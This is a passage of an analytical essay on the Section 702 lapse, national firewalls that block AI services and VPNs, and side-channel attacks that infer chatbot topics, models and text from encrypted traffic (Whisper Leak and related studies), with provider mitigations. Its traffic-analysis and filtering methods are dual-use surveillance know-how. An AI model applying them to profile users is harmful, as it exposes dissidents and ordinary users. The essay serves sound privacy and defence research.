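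In April 2026 PCLOB published a more favourable report. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the board's staff learned of several threats to lives and infrastructure that agencies had thwarted with the help of searches on Americans. The staff also suggested that FBI agents might now be searching too little. This evidence deserves some weight, but the board had only one member, two short of the quorum it needs for its oversight work, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

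### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree to renew it. One reason was that many Democrats withdrew their support over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

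The surveillance continued after the expiry. The court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets such approvals run their full term, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, they will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They have about 350,000 targets, so they could hardly continue at close to the present scale.

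In late November supporters were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Opponents want courts to approve searches on Americans first. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026), a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. The proposed warrant rule covers only Americans, so it would not protect foreigners who use American services.

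### Where AI misuse fits

In most AI misuse, the authorities do not know whom to look for, which is the kind of problem the phone records programme failed to solve. Contact chaining, which finds people through their contacts, would work even worse on chatbot traffic than it did on phone calls, because each user's only contact is a server that millions of others also use. From one known misuser, the first hop would lead to the AI company and the second to all its customers.

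Some people who misuse AI belong to groups that intelligence agencies already follow. House Intelligence Committee Democrats list hackers among the targets of Section 702, along with spies, terrorists and cartel leaders. If a foreign hacker under NSA surveillance asks an American chatbot to help write an attack program, the AI company may hold a readable copy of the whole exchange, and a Section 702 order might require the company to hand it over. Such orders apply to "electronic communication service providers", and in 2024 Congress extended them to what Goitein called "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The orders are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies receive them.

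That kind of surveillance could reveal what a known hacker does with AI, and perhaps who the hacker's accomplices are. It is of little use against a lone fraudster who has never contacted anyone on the target list, and the agencies are not allowed to use it to target Americans. Zazi needed advice on explosives and had to write to a person to get it, which is how the NSA found him. Someone in his position who could get the same advice from a chatbot would not need to contact a person under surveillance, and the only trace would be in the AI company's records.

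### When machines do the reading

Until recently, agencies were limited in what they could do with intercepted text because they had too few analysts to read it. An analyst who spends 15 seconds on each message needs about 4,200 hours, or two working years, to read a million of them. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $210,000.

A language model is thousands of times cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Suppose that each message, together with the instructions for judging it, comes to 200 tokens, and that the model replies with a verdict of 10 tokens. In 2025 Google charged 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million tokens written for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, a million messages cost:

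(200 million × $0.10 / million) + (10 million × $0.40 / million) = $20 + $4 = $24

A model ten times as expensive would cost $240, still about a thousandth of the analyst's wages. At the lower price, an agency could have a model read a billion messages a day for less than $9 million a year. The NSA spent about $25 million a year on the phone records programme from which the FBI learned two new things. An agency would probably run a model on its own secure computers, and it would also have to pay for storage and for transcribing phone calls, so its real costs would differ. But the agency would no longer need to select messages to keep down the cost of reading them.

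Intelligence agencies were using AI on intercepted communications well before chatbots. Dan Froomkin reported in *The Intercept* in 2015 that documents leaked by Snowden showed the NSA had been converting phone calls into searchable text for about a decade. In March 2025, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in *The Guardian* that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had built a language model from a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. The unit wanted a system that could answer questions about the people it was watching.

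American agencies also have modern language models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for US national security customers, which it said were better at handling classified documents and languages important to intelligence work. Anthropic said that agencies were already using the models, but did not say whether they were using them to read intercepted messages.

In an older experiment called SKYNET, the NSA used software to search the phone metadata of about 55 million people in Pakistan for unknown al-Qaeda couriers, according to 2012 slides that *The Intercept* published in 2015. The NSA trained the software on a handful of known couriers. With its threshold set to catch half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.008 percent of everyone else, less than a tenth of the rate for the hypothetical chatbot monitor described earlier. Across 55 million people,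 it would still flag about 4,400 innocent people. If Pakistan had 100 couriers, the software would find 50 of them, and only about 1 percent of the people it flagged would be couriers. It gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants.

A language model that reads whole messages has far better evidence than SKYNET had. It should also make fewer mistakes than a keyword search, because it can distinguish a "bomb" in a film review from an explosive. But at the false-positive rate of the chatbot monitor described earlier, a billion messages a day would still produce about a million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 21,000 analysts working eight-hour days and cost over $8 million a day, compared with $24,000 for the model to read the messages. A second model could remove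 some of the false alarms, but it would read the same text, which can be identical whether a toxicologist or a poisoner wrote it.

A model that can read a million messages for $24 also cannot read encrypted ones. When a grand jury demanded records from the end-to-end encrypted messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates on which the user had created the account and last connected.

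## National firewalls and blocked AI services

A state that cannot read encrypted traffic can still block it. China has done so for more than two decades with the Great Firewall, which filters traffic between Chinese networks and the rest of the internet. Russia has been building its own system since 2019. Both countries began by blocking news sites and social networks, and AI services have since faced restrictions in both. A government that banned a foreign AI model would probably enforce the ban with the same kind of equipment.

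### How a firewall recognises a connection

The simplest method is to have network equipment drop any data sent to a list of forbidden IP addresses. This takes little processing, but many sites can share one address, so a block can also affect sites that nobody meant to forbid. Blocking by name is more precise. The firewall looks for forbidden names in DNS lookups or in the message that opens a TLS connection, then gives a false answer or cuts the connection. This method will become less effective if websites adopt the new standard for hiding their names.

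Neither list is much help against a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all of a user's traffic and sends it through a server somewhere else. Companies use VPNs to connect staff to office systems, and people in censored countries use them to reach blocked sites. The firewall can detect only encrypted data going to an unfamiliar server, so it has to identify VPN traffic from patterns in that data. Some VPN software produces a characteristic pattern of bytes, called a signature. Otherwise the firewall must rely on statistics, such as how random the bytes are or how the size and timing of the packets vary. This kind of traffic analysis only has to identify the type of software, not what an AI user is discussing, but the result is still a guess and will sometimes be wrong about lawful traffic.

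### China's test for unreadable traffic

In November 2021 the Great Firewall began to block connections in which every byte is encrypted. Ordinary TLS connections, by contrast, open with a few recognisable bytes. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, presented at USENIX Security 2023, describes the blocking rule, which Wu, Sippe and colleagues inferred by sending test data through the firewall. The rule exempts anything that resembles a common protocol or readable text and blocks the rest.

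The researchers then ran the inferred rule on live traffic at a university's network tap and estimated that it would block about 0.6 percent of normal traffic if China applied it everywhere. The figure is low mainly because 89 percent of the traffic they saw matched TLS, which is easy to exempt. A university's traffic may differ from a whole country's, so the true figure for China could be higher or lower.

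China applied the rule to only some internet addresses. Wu and colleagues found that 98 percent of the addresses they tested were unaffected, and that the rest belonged to popular companies that rent out virtual servers. Even at the affected addresses, the firewall blocked only 26.3 percent of the connections that met its criteria. If false alarms were spread evenly, these two limits would reduce them from 6 in 1,000 connections to about 3 in 100,000.

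Sampling connections in this way weakens the blocking less than it seems to. Each time a connection triggered a block, the firewall cut off all traffic between that user and that service for three minutes. If each connection has an independent 26.3 percent chance of triggering a block, someone who opens ten has a 95 percent chance of being blocked at least once. Someone who uses a forbidden tool all day would be interrupted repeatedly, while an ordinary user whose traffic looked odd once would probably notice nothing.

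The blocking began two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee and stopped in March 2023, two days after the end of the parliamentary session that gave Xi Jinping a third term as president. Officials may accept more damage to ordinary traffic at politically sensitive times. If so, 0.6 percent was more than they wanted to risk permanently.

### Russia's 95 percent

Russia's state regulator, Roskomnadzor, centrally controls the filtering equipment installed in the networks of the country's telephone and internet companies. The equipment already recognises connections by address, name and signature. In November 2026, *Нейросеть решила, что вы используете VPN. И попробуйте теперь доказать обратное* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Roskomnadzor had added a machine-learning filter for 2.27 billion roubles, or about $28 million. Without decrypting anything, such a filter can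 estimate how likely a connection is to be a VPN from the size of its packets, the gaps between them, the length of the session and the balance of incoming and outgoing data. Roskomnadzor has not disclosed who developed the model or what exactly it can recognise.

A month earlier, Kommersant's *Пропускная дееспособность* (2026) had reported that Russia's digital ministry proposed using AI to block VPNs with 95 percent effectiveness. The figure was a target in a draft plan for 2030, not a test result, and the ministry said the current draft no longer contained it. TechRadar's *Russia's next tool to fight VPNs appears to be AI* called the numbers "scarily effective" in its headline. Roskomnadzor has published no accuracy or false-alarm figures for the filter it has since installed, so there is no evidence yet that blocking has improved.

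The only available error rate comes from an unnamed source in the network industry, who told Kommersant that it is currently 5 to 6 percent. It is unclear what this is a percentage of, which matters a great deal. Suppose a country's users open a billion connections, one in ten goes through a forbidden VPN, and the filter catches 95 percent of the VPN connections.

| Meaning of the error rate | Forbidden connections blocked | Other connections blocked | Precision |
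|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all other connections | 95 million | 45 million | 68% |
| 5% of the connections it blocks | 95 million | 5 million | 95% |
| For comparison: 0.6% of all other connections, as in the estimate for China | 95 million | 5.4 million | 95% |

The source probably meant the second. If the filter cut 5 percent of all lawful connections, a web page that needed 20 of them would lose at least one 64 percent of the time, and nearly everyone would notice. Under the second meaning, if 100 million people each opened 1,000 connections a day, the filter would still wrongly cut 500 million a day, or five per person.

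Those errors would hurt businesses most, because company VPNs, cloud services and voice calls can look statistically much like a forbidden VPN. Kommersant's source suggested using the model only to flag suspicious servers. Roskomnadzor could then connect to each server and block it only after confirming that it was a VPN. China's firewall has long tested suspicious servers in a similar way.

This kind of second stage can work because it adds different evidence. A machine can test within seconds whether a server behaves like a VPN, but no comparable test can show whether a chatbot user's question about toxins is sinister. VPN users are also far more common than serious AI misusers, so even a fairly crude VPN filter is right most of the time.

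The draft federal budget sets aside more than 89.9 billion roubles (about $1.1 billion) for cybersecurity infrastructure from 2026 to 2029, and Kommersant expects most of it to go to the filtering system. The ministry plans to increase the system's capacity two and a half fold, to 954 terabits per second, by 2030.

### Blocked by the state or refused by the company

An AI service can be unavailable in a country because the state blocks it or because the company refuses to serve people there. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China also blocks the site. Chinese developers could still build products on OpenAI's models through its programming interface until July 2024, when OpenAI cut off that access, as GZERO Media reported, although neither the US nor the Chinese government had forced it to.

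Government blocks and AI companies' own restrictions do not always coincide. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026), which measures blocking with automated connection attempts, found in April 2026 that every attempt to reach ChatGPT's site from China failed, while every attempt to reach the site of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, succeeded. People in China still could not use Claude freely, because Anthropic itself bars them. In Russia, only between 3.8 and 8.1 percent of attempts to reach five Western AI addresses went wrong in some way, and ordinary network faults may account for some of those problems.

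Russia has been inconsistent about foreign AI. Kodachigov's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) reports that the final version of the country's AI law dropped a general ban on foreign models. The law gives foreign systems already in use in sensitive fields until 2032 if their data stays in Russia. In September 2026, ChatGPT's site stopped opening for many Russians. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reported that access returned after a few hours and that connections had broken off before reaching OpenAI's servers. This looks more like filtering inside Russia than a refusal by OpenAI, but a technical fault could have produced the same symptoms.

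The companies themselves may have done more to keep Russians out. In October 2026 an engineer at the Russian firm MWS AI said that OpenAI and Anthropic did not always enforce their own bans carefully (Verpeta, 2026, *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*). A few weeks later Anthropic tightened its rules. Industry representatives estimated that up to 90 percent of Russian accounts might have lost access to Claude (ComNews, 2026, *До 90% владельцев аккаунтов Claude из России могли потерять доступ к сервису*). This figure is an upper limit, not a measurement, and some people who lost accounts may have opened new ones. Still, a company can examine a customer's account as well as the connection, so it has a better chance than a firewall of working out who the user is.

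Democracies have restricted Chinese AI by similar means. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months that spring, but existing users could keep using it. In January 2026 the chatbot was still the fourth most popular in the world, according to figures cited by Surfshark, which sells VPNs. Worldwide popularity is weak evidence of how well the Italian and Korean measures worked, however. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download.

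### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The best-studied ban began at the end of March 2023, when the same Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. OpenAI restored their access on 28 April. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could treat it as a natural experiment.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the output of 1,786 programmers in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared how output changed in the two groups over the same days, so that anything that affected all three countries would cancel out. On the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release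 a new version of their software. After that the difference disappeared.

That result was fragile, because it appeared in only one of four measures of activity and only among programmers with an organisation. The study made eight such comparisons across both groups for those two days. If the ban had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still have been "significant" by chance about a third of the time.

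*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the first version of the study, did not confirm the earlier finding. It used more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same ban, found an 8.7 percent fall in programmers' productivity. Because the studies disagree on whether the ban hurt productivity, its effect on output was probably small or very uneven.

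It might have been small because rival chatbots and GitHub's own AI assistant still worked in Italy, and because some programmers got round the ban. On the first working day, the share of Italian Google searches that concerned VPNs jumped by 52 points, on a scale where 100 is the highest share in the period. The number of people using one feature of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, rose by about 9 percent over the week.

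The searches died down within days. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky took this to mean that people had found what they were looking for. But searches would also have fallen if people had tried briefly and given up, and in the second version they call the evidence on bypass tools "tentative". Neither study counts how many Italians reached ChatGPT during the ban. That number would also affect the estimates of lost output. If half of the programmers had kept their access and lost no output, an average loss of 8.7 percent would mean a loss of about 17 percent for the rest.

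### ChatGPT's traces in scientific papers

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) came closer to measuring use in *Where there's a will there's a way*, which looked for ChatGPT's style in scientific papers from countries with and without legal access to it. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. This was easier because early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". They then applied the classifier to about 340,000 preprints (papers that scientists post online before a journal has accepted them).

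By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in 22.3 percent of preprints from China, where ChatGPT was banned, and in 11.1 percent of those from countries where it was legal. Some of these detections are false alarms, since the classifier also flagged 2 to 4.5 percent of papers from before ChatGPT's release. After subtracting the false alarms, China's share is still higher, at roughly 20 percent compared with 7 to 9 percent for countries with legal access.

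Chinese scientists may have more use for ChatGPT because they must publish in a foreign language, and they might have used it even more without the ban. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without legal access. This comparison partly addresses the difference in demand, but scientists in China may differ from those in South Korea or Japan in other ways that affect it.

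The evidence is less clear for the first ten weeks, before ChatGPT had any major rival. In biology and medicine, use was the same with or without legal access. In the other sciences, mainly computing, mathematics and physics, it was 2.1 percentage points lower where ChatGPT was banned. This difference was not statistically significant, with an uncertainty range from about 4.6 points lower to about 0.5 points higher. But so few papers showed signs of ChatGPT use then that even a 2-point reduction would have been large. The restrictions may have delayed some scientists for a couple of months, until a market in accounts and other workarounds developed.

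The classifier also measures only one use of ChatGPT, and only among scientists, who are unusually good with computers and unusually motivated because polished English helps their careers. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that workers in other fields might be less willing to make the effort to get around a block.

### How much friction is enough

Political scientists who study censorship use the term "friction" for the time and money it takes to get round a block. A block that can be bypassed can still keep most people out, because someone with only a mild interest in a site won't make the effort to reach it. In 2017 Ukraine banned VKontakte, a Russian social network. Yevgeniy Golovchenko found that activity on the site fell even though most users were technically able to get round the ban, and that people with close ties to Russia were at least as likely to be affected as others. Yuyu Chen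 and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked sites, and found that access alone did not make them seek out uncensored news. Bao and colleagues cite similar research on digital piracy, where bans fail to stop committed users but may discourage casual ones.

Friction works less well when a ban suddenly takes away something people use every day. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got tools to bypass the firewall, which also gave them access to other blocked sites. Chatbots are probably now more like Instagram in 2014 than like foreign news in Beijing. But they are also easier to replace, and users who can switch to a similar legal chatbot have less reason to get around the block. That would explain why the Italian ban produced a burst of interest in VPNs but little lasting disruption.

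Whether a ban that some people evade is good enough depends on its purpose. Italy wanted OpenAI to address its privacy concerns, and OpenAI did so within a month, even though some Italians had found a way around the ban in the meantime. A government that wants to protect its own AI companies from competition only needs to keep most customers off foreign services. A ban might also reduce fraud by people who would not bother to look for another tool.

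A national block on AI services is a poor defence against a few determined people. A block that stopped 95 percent of would-be attackers would let through one in 20, whereas even the less strict version of Bostrom's scenario allows only one in 800. Someone planning a serious crime also has more reason to get round the block than a student who wants help with an essay.

A firewall can recognise a connection to ChatGPT or to a VPN, but it cannot tell whether the user is a fraudster or a student. *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (CNews, 2026) reports that Russian investigators have begun to cite VPN use when they ask courts to keep suspects in custody. The added legal risk may well deter people from using VPNs, but VPN use is weak evidence of a crime. If every criminal used a VPN and half of everyone else did too, finding one on a suspect's phone would only double the odds of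 guilt. As a state blocks more sites, more ordinary people install VPNs, and VPN use becomes weaker evidence against any one of them.

A ban can also make misuse harder to find. A careless fraudster shut out of a mainstream chatbot may go to a service that keeps no records of his requests, or one that would never share its records with the government that imposed the ban. The specialists quoted by ComNews expected the loss of Claude to increase Russians' interest in Chinese AI.

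## What encrypted AI traffic gives away

A firewall can recognise a connection to a chatbot without learning anything about the conversation. But the size and timing of the encrypted data depend on what the chatbot writes. Since 2024, researchers have used both to infer the topic of a conversation, the model that wrote the answers and sometimes much of the text. Most of these researchers were warning about privacy, but their results also indicate how much AI misuse a state could detect without breaking the encryption or asking the AI company for help.

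### Why a chatbot leaks

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and an English token averages about four and a half characters. Most chatbots stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading immediately. Each piece travels in its own encrypted record.

TLS hides a record's content but not its length. Nearly all chatbots use ciphers that encrypt text without padding it, so each encrypted record is longer than its text by a fixed amount. Suppose this amount is 200 bytes and a model answers "Yes, it is illegal." in six tokens, sent one per record. Counting spaces, the tokens are 3, 1, 3, 3, 8 and 1 characters long. An observer sees records of 203, 201, 203, 203, 208 and 201 bytes, and can subtract 200 from each to get the token lengths. The time between records reveals a little more, because some services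 use shortcuts that produce predictable words faster.

A sequence of several hundred token lengths fits far fewer sensible texts than a sequence of six. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to translate these sequences into English, and it could often reconstruct what a chatbot had written. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to each piece of a chatbot's response. Other services already sent several tokens at a time. Either practice hides the exact token lengths that this method needs.

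### The Whisper Leak experiment

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft security researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise one chosen topic, a less ambitious goal that might still work without exact lengths. They picked the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" For comparison, they took 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.

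The researchers asked each of 28 models every version of the money laundering question 100 times and each unrelated question once, for up to 21,716 exchanges per model. They added random extra spaces to the questions, which kept the services from answering repeats from a stored copy. They kept only the size of each encrypted record and the time since the previous one.

They then trained three kinds of classifier on these numbers. One combined many decision trees, another was a neural network that reads a sequence in order, and the third was an adapted version of BERT, an older language model. Each classifier was trained on 80 of the 100 phrasings and tested on the other 20, so it could not succeed by memorising questions. The researchers repeated the procedure five times with different random selections and reported the median.

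The paper's main score averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing would score about 50 percent in this test. The best classifier scored at least 98 percent for 13 of the 28 models and more than 97 percent for another four. (The paper's text counts 17 models above 98 percent, but its detailed results don't support that.) Google's Gemini models leaked less, with scores of 82 to 84 percent, and one of Amazon's models had the lowest score at 71 percent.

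Record sizes mattered much more than timing. For the largest model from the French company Mistral, sizes alone gave a score of 100 percent, while timing alone gave at most 64 percent. Sending several tokens together was not a reliable protection. The score for Alibaba's Qwen models was still 99 percent, even though they sent more than four tokens at a time.

A state could afford to copy the method. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025), an interview about the experiment, McDonald said collecting the data for one provider took about a week on a rented machine. Bar Or added that an observer might need a separate classifier for each AI model. The observer doesn't need examples from real users, because it can ask the chatbot the questions itself. It can also record traffic now and classify it later.

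### One conversation in ten thousand

Almost half of the conversations in the test were about money laundering. In real traffic the share would be far smaller, so precision would be lower.

McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. At that ratio, for 17 models, the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations with 100 percent precision. For eight of those models, it caught half with the same precision. Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concluded that a government agency or internet provider could reliably identify users who asked about sensitive topics.

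The evidence for this is much weaker than the figure of 100 percent suggests. It means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but a small test can easily miss a rare error. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarm among *n* innocent conversations is

(1 − *f*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*nf*)

If a detector's false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* harmless samples falls to 5 percent when *nf* is about 3. A test with no false alarms therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*.

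Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.026 percent. At that rate, with 10,000 innocent conversations for each target and 10 percent recall, there would be about 26 false alarms for each target caught, a precision of about 4 percent.

The real test was probably smaller. The paper never states how many unrelated questions it held out, and its description puts all of them into training and validation, which can't be right because measuring precision requires innocent cases. The results for the less vulnerable models suggest that it held out about 2,343. Projected precision is 10.5 percent at 50 percent recall for several models and 2.3 percent at 10 percent recall for several others, and one false alarm among about 2,343 innocent conversations would produce both figures. That number is also 20 percent of 11,716, the same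 share as the held-out phrasings. If the test was that size, the precision could be as low as 0.8 percent at 10 percent recall.

| Innocent conversations tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Lowest plausible precision at 10% recall | Lowest plausible precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,343 (probable size of the test) | 0.13% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 11,716 (all the unrelated questions) | 0.026% | 4% | 16% |
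| 300,000 | 0.001% | 50% | 83% |

Running the trial five times does not solve the problem. All five trials drew on the same 11,716 questions, so pooling their results could not improve on the second row.

These are worst cases, and the true precision may be far higher. For the eight most exposed models, the classifier separated the two groups so cleanly that its real error rate is probably well below the limit. But the test was too small to show whether the conversations it flags would almost all be about the topic or whether more than 99 in 100 would be false alarms. If people held a billion conversations a day and 100,000 of them were about the topic, a classifier with 10 percent recall would find 10,000 of those and raise anywhere from zero to about 1.3 million false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or themselves say the projection should be read conservatively.

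The unrelated questions were also easy to tell apart from the target. They covered topics like rainbows and coding courses, and a random sample would include few about tax evasion or bank secrecy. Bar Or recalled in the interview that the classifier correctly ignored a question about laundering machines but gave low scores to some questions about real money laundering. Nobody measured how often it confused neighbouring topics. In the earlier study of hijacked AI agents, precision fell to a third when the innocent cases were harder.

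However, a determined observer could do better than the experiment. The classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer could combine several conversations by the same user.

### What the providers changed

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's defence, which Microsoft copied, adds a string of random length to each piece of the answer.

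Padding of this kind lowered the score for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. With OpenAI's version, grouping tokens in fives lowered the score by 3.5 points, and inserting dummy packets by 4.8. Dummy packets typically double or triple the traffic.

Microsoft considers its padded service no longer at practical risk, despite the score of 92.9 percent. That is plausible for rare topics. In the main experiment, the unpadded version of this model scored 93.4 percent, yet its projected precision at 10 percent recall was only 2.3 percent, or more than 40 false alarms for each real case. A fairly small drop in the score can therefore make the method useless for finding one conversation in 10,000.

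Smaller services may remain exposed. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of setting up an AI application and found full defences in only one. Most developers who build on another company's model can't add padding, because it requires changing how the answer is streamed.

One attack tries to recover the whole conversation. The attacker first uses the same application as the victim, as an ordinary customer, and stores many conversations along with the traffic they produce. After observing a victim's traffic, the attacker looks up the most similar stored examples and has a language model write an answer that fits the observed sizes. A second model infers the question from that answer, and the process repeats until the guess stops improving. In medical and legal applications, the attack recovered about 70 percent of the information in each conversation, and a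 simpler classifier identified the topic about 90 percent of the time.

These are narrow applications in which many users ask similar things. A medical service that starts with a questionnaire gives an attacker far fewer possibilities to consider than a general chatbot does. The study also counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was at least 50 percent similar to the original. That level of similarity may be enough to embarrass a patient, but it would be poor evidence in court.

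### Which model, and what kind of task

An observer might also want to know which AI model someone is using. A state that had banned a model could then look for people using it through another company's address.

For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues sent each of 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, a total of 60,000 exchanges. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7 percent of the time using only packet sizes, timing and direction. The most useful feature was the pattern of bursts, or runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 98.5 percent with five possible models to 92.2 percent with twenty.

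However, people can choose among far more than twenty models, and the classifier had to pick one from its list even if the right model was not there. Pouryousef and colleagues also caution that it recognises the whole system serving a model, including software and settings, so the same model might look different on another company's computers.

The prompts came from six categories, such as summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems. The abstract reports 76.7 percent accuracy in identifying the category, but the detailed results give 67.4 percent when the classifier used only the answers and was tested on prompts that were not in its training data. Random guessing would be right 16.7 percent of the time.

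The category closest to AI misuse is "adversarial requests". If the numbered results follow the order in which the paper lists the categories, the classifier caught 71.2 percent of these requests, and 66.4 percent of the exchanges it flagged as adversarial were adversarial. Adversarial requests made up a sixth of the data, so these figures imply that the classifier also flagged about 7 percent of the other exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were adversarial, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each adversarial request it caught.

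The classifier may also have learned to recognise refusals. A model that rejects a harmful request often replies with a short, standard text, which would be easy to spot in the traffic. When the model complies, the answer may look like any other explanation or piece of code. An observer would then mostly find failed attempts. The study didn't separate refusals from compliant answers, so this is only a possibility.

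The study's conditions also favoured the observer. The models were small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. The researchers captured the traffic before it mixed with other internet traffic, and they knew exactly where each exchange began and ended.

Traffic from groups of AI agents reveals more than traffic from single answers, because each kind of task produces its own pattern of requests and replies. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. The benchmark includes 2,838 runs of several agents working together on one of ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. The abstract reports up to 90.7 percent accuracy in identifying the task, while the detailed results show 85 to 86 percent. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when the researchers trained the classifier on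 groups that coordinated in one way and tested it on groups that coordinated in another. Companies organise their agents in many ways, so an observer would probably identify tasks less accurately than the abstract reports.

The mix of agents a person uses can also hint at their occupation. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall). It then used the mix of agents to predict which of 12 broad occupational groups the person belonged to. The right group was among its top three predictions for 73.9 percent of simulated users in jobs that make heavy use of AI, 58.9 percent of simulated users across all occupations, and 69.1 percent of 49 real people. Three random guesses would include the right group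 25 percent of the time if the groups were equally common. This could help an agency build a profile of someone it already follows, but an occupation is very weak evidence of misuse.

### A topic is not an offence

The 100 questions about money laundering in Whisper Leak cover whether it is illegal, what the penalties are and how the law defines it, but not how to do it. Law students, bank employees and crime novelists ask such questions, while professional launderers already know the answers. If one in 1,000 of the people asking were laundering money, even a classifier that never mistook the topic would flag 999 innocent people for every launderer.

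Missing real misuse is at least as serious a problem. A fraudster who asks an AI to write a polite email from a bank produces much the same traffic as a bank employee who makes the same request. Someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps may never mention a suspicious topic.

A government that punishes people for asking about a protest or a banned book only needs to recognise the topic of a conversation. Microsoft names protest, banned material, elections and journalism as topics that oppressive governments might target. This kind of surveillance is therefore a greater threat to dissidents than to most criminals.

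Police could treat a recognised topic only as a lead, and ask the AI company for the conversation before doing anything else. The text would provide the new evidence that a second stage of screening needs. But a company willing to hand over conversations can search them for misuse itself, much more accurately than surveillance of the traffic can, because it can read them. Traffic surveillance is most useful when a state has no power over the company, for example because the company is abroad, but then the state usually can't get the text either.

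### When the destination is enough

Some investigators do not need to know what a conversation is about. For example, an employer looking for AI agents that its staff have installed without permission only has to establish that a program is communicating with an AI model.

Even this is difficult. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a company's network equipment can detect an encrypted connection, often to a host that many unrelated services share, but not which program opened it. Looking for agent-like behaviour on the computer does not solve the problem, because many ordinary tools for installing software also keep a connection open and run commands. In their tests, two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every "behavioural twin", a program that acts like an agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI.

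Their own tool, Agent Detector, runs on employees' Windows computers and compares the services each program contacts with a list of 184 entries for AI services. It also looks at installed software and settings, but never reads content. In a test with 12 artificial agents, it flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the five runs. The test used a single computer, so it is weak evidence of how the tool would perform across a large company.

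Agent Detector's main weakness is timing. When an AI service shares a host with other services, the computer keeps a record of which name it looked up for only one to five minutes, and Agent Detector scans once an hour. About one scan in three detected an agent that worked on and off. If scans were independent, the tool would have a 96 percent chance of detecting such an agent at least once in an eight-hour day.

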